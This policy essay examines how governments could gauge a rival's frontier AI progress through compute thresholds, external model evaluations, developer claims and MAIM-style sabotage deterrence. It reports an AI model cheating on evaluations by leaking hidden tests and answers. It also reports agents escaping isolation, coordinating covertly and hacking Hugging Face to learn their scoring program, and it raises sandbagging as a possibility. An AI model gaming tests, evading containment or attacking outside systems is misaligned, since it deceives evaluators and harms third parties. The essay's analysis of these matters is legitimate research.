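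Erben and colleagues make a good case for rules based on a training-compute threshold. A developer has to plan a large run in detail, so it would usually know one to three weeks before pretraining starts that the model will exceed the threshold, whereas a test score has to wait until there is a model to test. Outside experts can check the compute figure from records of chip use without seeing the model's weights. Because compute is expensive, the rule mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. It is also hard to avoid at the frontier, since a developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model.

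The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that the compute needed for a given ability falls over time. If it falls threefold a year, developers can match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A regulator concerned with a particular ability would have to keep lowering the threshold. But developers are also using more compute each year, so a lower threshold would cover more models than regulators could examine.

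Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a level of ability. That is sensible for a regulator with limited staff, but less useful to a state monitoring a rival. If a rival passed the threshold, that would show it was among the year's biggest users of training compute, not that it had gained any particular ability.

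Regulators also have to decide which compute to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error of 30% in a developer's estimate. Developers must count the compute used to generate private training data, including examples they discard, but can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a distillation teacher. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then a student with 3% of that, as in DistilBERT's case. The student's training would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold unless generating the teacher's answers adds enough compute to reach it. The student might still be nearly as able as the teacher.

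Some improvements use too little compute to detect by monitoring chips, power or data centres. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers, using about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about one 80,000th of the compute used to train the original model. Its average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues propose letting developers leave out methods that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for details.

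CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a single-dimension threshold departs from the Act's technologically neutral approach, which originally looked at what an AI system was for. The Commission accepts part of this criticism. It uses a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, and for that threshold it calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports. But it considers compute the best measure available for now.

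These rules depend on developers reporting their own figures, and the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A rival's military laboratory faces no such penalty. To judge whether the laboratory had passed a threshold, an intelligence agency would have to make its own estimate of the FLOP used, with all the uncertainty in the worked example.

### Whether compute sets a minimum

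A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that comparing bombs to AI models is useful because both depend on something few actors have enough of. Bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, and training large language models requires advanced chips. The supply of chips is in some ways even easier to control than the supply of uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But the same article argues that AI has no real counterpart to fissile material and that compute is only the closest thing to one.

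Inspectors can learn something about a state's intentions from its uranium, because power stations mostly use uranium at low enrichment and bombs need it at high enrichment. The forum post *Governability by design* says this difference makes nuclear energy easier to govern. Chips don't reveal intentions in this way, because the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model.

The minimum amount also changes much faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year. If the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 had fallen at that rate, it would have been under one kilogram after three years, and inspectors would have had to look for smaller amounts in more places each year.

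Still, a capable model probably needs some minimum amount of pretraining at any given time. Erben and colleagues think that post-training works only on a model that has already had enough of it. The evidence on small models is mixed. Researchers once needed a model with about 34 billion weights to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on good examples later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion weights from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute originally used to train it. But small models that do well on one test tend to lack the general reasoning of larger ones. One recent study suggests that reasoning improves across a broad range of tests at around 1.6 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Erben and colleagues expect such figures to keep changing.

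Compute therefore sets a minimum requirement mainly for a state that wants to be first. Developers have so far needed a great many chips to surpass every existing model, both for experiments and for the final training run, and the best software may not help much without them. A state willing to reach the same capability a year later needs far fewer chips, and one that steals a finished model's weights needs none for training. Epoch expects any ability that appears at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year, partly because open-weight models small enough for a personal computer are not far behind.

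A shortage of chips is thus better evidence about a rival than an abundance of them, but only if the observer has found most of the chips, which is difficult. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 large AI systems worldwide and estimates that it captured only 10 to 20% of the total.

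## Testing a rival's models and reading its public claims

An analyst who counts chips may misjudge the compute behind a rival's model by a factor of 100. Running the model removes most of that guesswork, and a government can do so whenever a developer publishes the weights. Published weights are the closest thing in AI to the radioactive dust that American aircraft collected after the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Many laboratories can examine them without permission and return to them years later with better methods. But the developer chooses which weights to publish and when.

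### Running the model on your own computers

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested Chinese models and published the results.

The Beijing company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or swap in a different model. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had reported.

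AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, along with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit a technically minded novice, and eight need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

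The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack without help. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and works through 32 steps. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. It ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

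AISI concluded that the two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI puts less weight on the ranges, because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders. AISI warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these results, and it does not treat the narrower gap as a forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured, and GLM-5.2 matched only the models that came before them.

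CAISI tests a wider range of abilities. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in May 2026, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, and it committed itself to them in advance so that it could not pick the ones that suited a conclusion. It combined the results with the same kind of formula that Epoch AI uses. V4 came out about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. Some of CAISI's scores show why the two accounts differ:

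| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

All three models score at least 90% on the science and mathematics tests, so those tests barely separate them. V4 falls behind on the harder tests. Part of that gap may arise because PortBench and that set of puzzles are not public, so developers can't train on their questions. But V4 also trailed on the hacking benchmark, which is public. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4 scores 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a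 task that V4 solves half the time.

Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 were also too generous. The company placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In hacking, CAISI found it similar to Opus 4.6, as AISI had on its short tasks. Because the two agencies used partly different tests, their agreement deserves more trust than either result alone.

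Other published measures give different impressions of the race. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October that the best Chinese models trailed by just 3% on LiveBench, a public benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap might widen to as much as nine months. Both could be right, because the 3% is a difference of 2.3 points between two scores in the low eighties, and a developer might still need many months to close it.

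Better numbers may not settle the argument in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people there how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that American judgements of the gap depend less on benchmarks than on fear that China has some advantage the benchmarks miss.

### Models that outsiders cannot run

Evaluators have much less freedom to test a model when its developer has promised to release the weights but hasn't yet done so. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the two agencies could run only some of their hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on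 one benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of those tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. That run matters more than the average to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

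A developer can also finish a model and not release it. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, so nobody outside the company can buy or download the model.

The best evidence on how much unreleased models matter comes from Anthropic. Four researchers from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the company. On 5 November 2026 they reported that its models were improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years on well-specified tests, mostly because AI was helping with the research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released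 models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so most readers cannot check METR's reasoning.

Private models also distort estimates of how far China is behind, because those estimates compare release dates. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one six months after the American one came out. If the American company had held its model back for three months and the Chinese company for one, they reached that capability eight months apart. If the American company had waited one month and the Chinese company five, the real gap is two months. AISI and CAISI can measure the six months between releases precisely and still not know whether the real gap is eight months or two.

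Even with the weights, evaluators may get less out of a model than its owner does. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a short prompt, recommended by Z.ai, that mostly tells the model how to format its answer. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place, though anyone with the weights can remove them. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A rival's own engineers would remove the refusals, fine-tune the model for the job and use their best harness. A model might also underperform on purpose, though METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after an AI review of the model's reasoning. A test by outsiders therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

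*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, presents a mathematical model of how testers track a danger that grows over time. In the model, testing can fail because the estimate of the danger is biased or because testers notice late that the danger has passed a threshold. The paper traces both failures to uncertainty about how abilities develop and to competition between AI companies.

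Invented but plausible figures show how a delay builds up. Suppose a government cares about a score of 160 on Epoch's index, and the best models gain 14 points a year. If its evaluators get 3.5 points less out of each model than the developer does, their estimate reaches 160 three months late. If the developer also keeps each model private for two months, and the evaluators take three weeks to test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, the government learns that a model has reached 160 nearly six months after it happened. If progress were twice as fast, the first delay would be shorter, but the models would gain more than 6 points while the government waited for the release and the test.

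### One model with three time horizons

METR had far better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, than a foreign government could expect, and it still could not settle on one measurement. To rate a model by its time horizon, METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then tests which ones the model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

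METR's method amounts to fitting a curve like this one:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With β at 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time and 16-hour tasks 20% of the time.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Sol using the final model, a version without the usual safety restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate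 of the horizon depended on how it scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap represents about 18 months of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

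Each treatment has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the second interval extends to more than five working years. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. A government worried about hacking might still care most about the third figure, since finding an answer that somebody has tried to hide is close to the skill it fears.

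METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

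The time-horizon scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that would shift the date on which a model reached any given horizon by almost five months. An outsider can trust METR's estimate of the rate of progress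 more than any single date on its chart.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which it presented on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. The models did much worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

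OpenAI's figures for its own research staff also look less impressive than METR's chart. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). These figures put the task length at which the agents succeed half the time nearer three hours than a week. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work, because benchmark designers favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. He is probably right about the present gap, but his claim that real-world ability is also growing much more slowly rests on a short period of data, from June to October. If a government had set its threshold at a one-week horizon, Astra would now meet it on one respectable measure,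 while OpenAI's agents would fall short by a factor of more than ten on another.

### Thresholds that developers declare

Developers sometimes announce that a model has reached a danger level they defined. OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the highest level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical for hacking, Reuters reported. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the most powerful hacking abilities restricted.

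This is the nearest any developer has come to announcing a test explosion. It deserves some credence because OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls and also limited what most customers could buy, whereas Molotov gave up nothing when he boasted about the bomb in 1947. However, an AI company might also gain from a reputation for building formidable models, and nothing visible to outsiders happened on 1 September. OpenAI wrote the definition and decided when the evidence met it, moving from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification in 25 days. A state laboratory that reached the same level would have little reason to announce it.

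OpenAI made a second claim on 6 September, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. The qualifier "well-defined" matters, because in OpenAI's November figures the agents failed about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A foreign analyst who read only the September announcement would have overestimated how much OpenAI had automated.

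Outsiders sometimes think a company has crossed its own line before the company says so. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report on Anthropic and wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the company seemed to have already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much". This kind of threshold matters most for intelligence recursion, yet people with detailed knowledge of the company could not date it or agree on a number for the speed-up.

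Claims to have reached AGI are even looser. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize said that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, because its puzzles are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not.

One contract tried to make AGI a verifiable event. Under terms that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft announced in October 2025, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel did so. The companies revised the deal in April 2026 so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, which removed the main reason to ask the panel for a verdict. The companies may have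 preferred a fixed date to a finding that either side could dispute, even though, unlike rival states, they had lawyers, a contract and access to the models.

### A warning and a break-in

Some signs of growing ability become public without a developer announcing them. AISI says the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 prompted international warnings about hacking. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning in June. Such a warning shows that intelligence agencies are worried, but a government outside the alliance cannot reanalyse it the way Norwegian seismologists reanalysed the signal from Lop Nur.

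A more dramatic sign came on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

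The break-in was detectable, as a tremor is, but the public knew about it for four days before learning its source. OpenAI traced the attack to itself, and METR could reconstruct the motive because it had evidence of the agents' messages and reasoning. If agents escaped from a secret state laboratory in the same way, the victim would find a break-in that human hackers might also have carried out, and the laboratory could withhold the messages.

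## Deciding when to act without a confirmed crossing

A government that suspects a rival is close to superintelligence may have to act on signs as indirect as these. The best-known proposal for how it should act is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they argue that if every capable state knows this, none will dare to try.

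### What MAIM requires a state to see

A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Either danger would give its rivals a reason to attack first.

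Hendrycks and his co-authors want to make those attacks predictable. They describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians. They think sabotage is feasible because the best models need billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too large and hot to hide easily, and because most AI companies have poor security.

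MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A state retaliates for a nuclear attack that it knows has happened, whereas under MAIM it attacks before the rival has harmed it, because of what it thinks the rival is about to have. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American use of force against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt but doesn't help their case, because American and Israeli assessments differed on whether Iran was building a bomb at all.

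The attacker therefore has to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and his co-authors name intelligence recursion as the activity most worth deterring, because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They reason that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. To deter it, a state has to find out whether AI systems in a rival's laboratories are doing research without people, and on what scale, early enough to intervene. It also has to avoid mistaking a data centre that serves customers for one that runs such a project.

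### Four obstacles to observation

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could see this much. He argues in AI Frontiers that analysts would rely too heavily on chips, compute and data centres. New algorithms, model designs and better ways of learning from data may matter as much, and they leave fewer traces, as officials found when DeepSeek surprised them. He wants analysts to track talent and energy too, though a longer list of indicators also increases the risk of false alarms.

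Arnold also thinks that progress may come in spurts too fast for spies or inspectors to track. If a superpower believed its rival was near a breakthrough, it could wait for better information or attack at once. It would also know that the rival was weighing the same choice, so each side might strike early because it expected the other to.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They don't cite a specific projection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Arnold cites, described a fast takeoff that would take minutes, hours or days. Nobody has observed a recursion, so there is no direct evidence for either estimate. Whether a government thinks it can safely wait depends largely on which estimate it accepts.

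Monitoring is harder when development is spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, some of them working at several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks Chinese spies have an easier job than American ones, because Western laboratories guard their secrets poorly and China's security services face fewer legal limits when they hunt for foreign agents. However, Chinese companies publish more of their models. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI-assisted inspection to help once development needs fewer chips, but Arnold objects that those tools don't exist yet.

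The fourth obstacle is the spying itself. An agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the methods behind it too, so the rival can't tell whether the agent is there to monitor its work or to copy it. A state may also spread false reports that it is behind, and MAIM gives it an extra reason to do so, because looking advanced invites sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and need little excuse, which is surely true but doesn't make the spying less provocative.

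Their broader reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give some support for this, although the passage is about racing in general. They write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments could look at the same evidence, each conclude that it was stronger, and go to war. They add that a secret cyberattack might have weakened one side without its knowledge.

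MAIM did not create the observability problem, but it does affect how a government responds to bad information. After a false alarm, a state with no plan to attack may waste money, while a state with a doctrine of preventive sabotage may start a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja think that agreed escalation rungs and regular talks would make this less likely than improvised pre-emption would. That requires both sides to understand the arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM can deter only if the important people already believe in it, and that some people will always be unaware of it. They add that the risk of escalation rises both under a deterrence regime and in an open race.

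### Where to draw the line

David Abecassis's MIRI essay *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The other four concern whether the threat is believable, whether the threatened harm outweighs what the rival would gain, and whether the rival's leaders respond to such harm at all.

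Any 20-kiloton explosion would violate a ban on large nuclear tests, seismometers would record it, and diplomats can describe the ban in a sentence. A ban on fully automated AI research is much harder to monitor. It also leaves very little room for error, because a laboratory could use the same systems for ordinary programming one week and for building their successors the next. If the line were drawn earlier, at the ability to automate research, a company that only wanted a better programming assistant might cross it anyway, because developers improve a system's programming, reasoning and research skills together.

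A rival can also approach a line in steps too small to justify a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Suppose AI makes a company's researchers 10% faster, then 15%, then 20%. No single step looks like a bid for dominance, and a government that tolerated one step will struggle to explain bombing its rival over the next. Wildeford and Delaney make the same point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, asking at which stage of gradual American progress China is supposed to act.

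Abecassis argues that MAIM's way of obtaining better information is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs those inspections to tell when a rival has crossed the line, and so to make a precise threat. The state could instead threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or even factories, but that is close to blackmail, and Abecassis knows of no precedent for it. Hendrycks and Khoja did not address the circularity directly, though their claim that laboratories are easy to spy on today suggests an answer. Espionage might supply enough information for a first threat, and inspections could follow. That depends on laboratories staying easy to spy on, and a laboratory that expects sabotage has a strong reason to improve its security.

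Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line, though they agree that a threat triggered by "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no state has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work with undefined words such as "reasonable". Governments could start with a loose line and refine it through talks. If the talks failed, a first act of mild sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

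This is a fair point about what a state promises to do, but the state still has to know what has happened. If an attack blacked out Chicago, Washington would know at once, and the only open question would be how it would respond. The same is true of Taiwan, Abecassis's example of deterrence. The United States is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight, but nobody could miss an invasion. With automated AI research, the event itself is hard to see. A rival that is unsure both what Washington would do and what it can detect has more reason to take a chance. The power-grid example is also weak evidence, because other states may not have wanted to attack the grid.

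Other critics think the threat would fail even if the line were clear. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in a critique of MAIM that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can still be useful against a state determined to go ahead. The state might choose a less alarming method than recursion to avoid attack, or divert money from research to protecting its laboratories.

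The three RAND critics also feared that, because the critical moment is so hard to recognise, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which might lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that sabotage could provoke retaliation. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might respond to a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response.

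Wildeford and Delaney also list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of them, including a clear line and clear visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja object that some of these features are needed only for retaliation. A state that sabotages a project is not responding to an attack, so it has no attacker to identify, and the threat may deter even if the saboteur stays anonymous. Their argument removes the need for attribution but not for visibility. A commenter who defended MAIM beneath the article conceded that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thought this mattered little while laboratories have poor security and few large data centres.

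### What a weak signal justifies

The importance of visibility depends on how often a government would be wrong and how much harm its errors would do. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these error rates for AI.

Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has crossed the line. It has an indicator, built from chip purchases, electricity use and intercepted messages, that sounds an alarm in 80% of cases where the rival has crossed and in 10% of cases where it hasn't. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would have crossed in 50. The indicator would detect 40 of those crossings and give 95 false alarms in the other 950 situations. Since 40 of the 135 alarms would be genuine, an alarm raises the chance of a real crossing from 5% to about 30%.

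A signal as good as a test explosion might detect 95% of crossings and give a false alarm in only 0.1% of other cases. In the same 1,000 situations, it would give about 47 or 48 real alarms and one false one, so an alarm would mean a crossing about 98% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. If the first indicator caught 95% of crossings but still gave false alarms in 10% of other cases, the chance that an alarm meant a crossing would rise only from 30% to 33%.

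The government then has to decide whether 30% is enough to justify a strike. Suppose a mistaken strike does 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does 5, and let *p* be the chance that the rival has crossed. The expected harm is 1 − *p* from striking and 5*p* from waiting. Striking is better when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one in six (about 17%). At 30% the government should strike, although there is a 70% chance that the rival has not crossed.

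Different assumptions can reverse that decision:

| Assumption changed | Chance of a crossing after an alarm | Striking pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 17% |
| Chance before the alarm is 1% | 7% | 17% |
| False alarms occur in 2% of cases | 68% | 17% |
| A missed crossing costs only twice as much as a mistaken strike | 30% | 33% |
| A strike stops the rival only half the time | 30% | 29% |
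| Same, and a justified strike costs as much as a mistaken one | 30% | 40% |
| A missed crossing costs 20 times as much as a mistaken strike | 30% | 5% |

After an alarm from the test-like signal, the chance that the rival had crossed the threshold would be at least 90%, even if the government had initially put it at 1%, so none of the other changes would alter the decision. With the weak indicator, the decision depends on numbers that the government can't measure and may choose to fit its fears.

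The first of those numbers is the chance before any alarm. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. An American analyst who accepted this might start from 1% and recommend doing nothing after an alarm, while one who thought China was hiding a project might start from 5% and recommend a strike on the same evidence.

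The harm from missing a crossing is even harder to estimate. Hendrycks and his co-authors say it could mean total domination or human extinction. A government that took that literally might judge a missed crossing 20 times as bad as a mistaken strike, and would then favour striking when the probability of a crossing was just below 5%, even before any alarm. But a mistaken strike might also start a nuclear war, which would raise that threshold. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. In the exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese players covertly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either.

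That pattern makes sense if mistakes on the lower rungs of the ladder do little harm. Suppose a mistaken act of covert sabotage is a tenth as bad as a mistaken missile strike, and the sabotage works equally well. Then sabotage is worthwhile whenever the probability that the rival has crossed the line is above about 2%, so a government that starts at 5% would carry it out constantly, without waiting for an alarm. The ladder may make large attacks rarer and small ones routine, which would leave both sides angrier and more secretive.

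False alarms also add up. Suppose the United States and China each checked such an indicator every three months, neither had crossed the line, and each reading was independent. The chance of at least one false alarm between them within a year would be 57%, compared with under 1% for the test-like signal.

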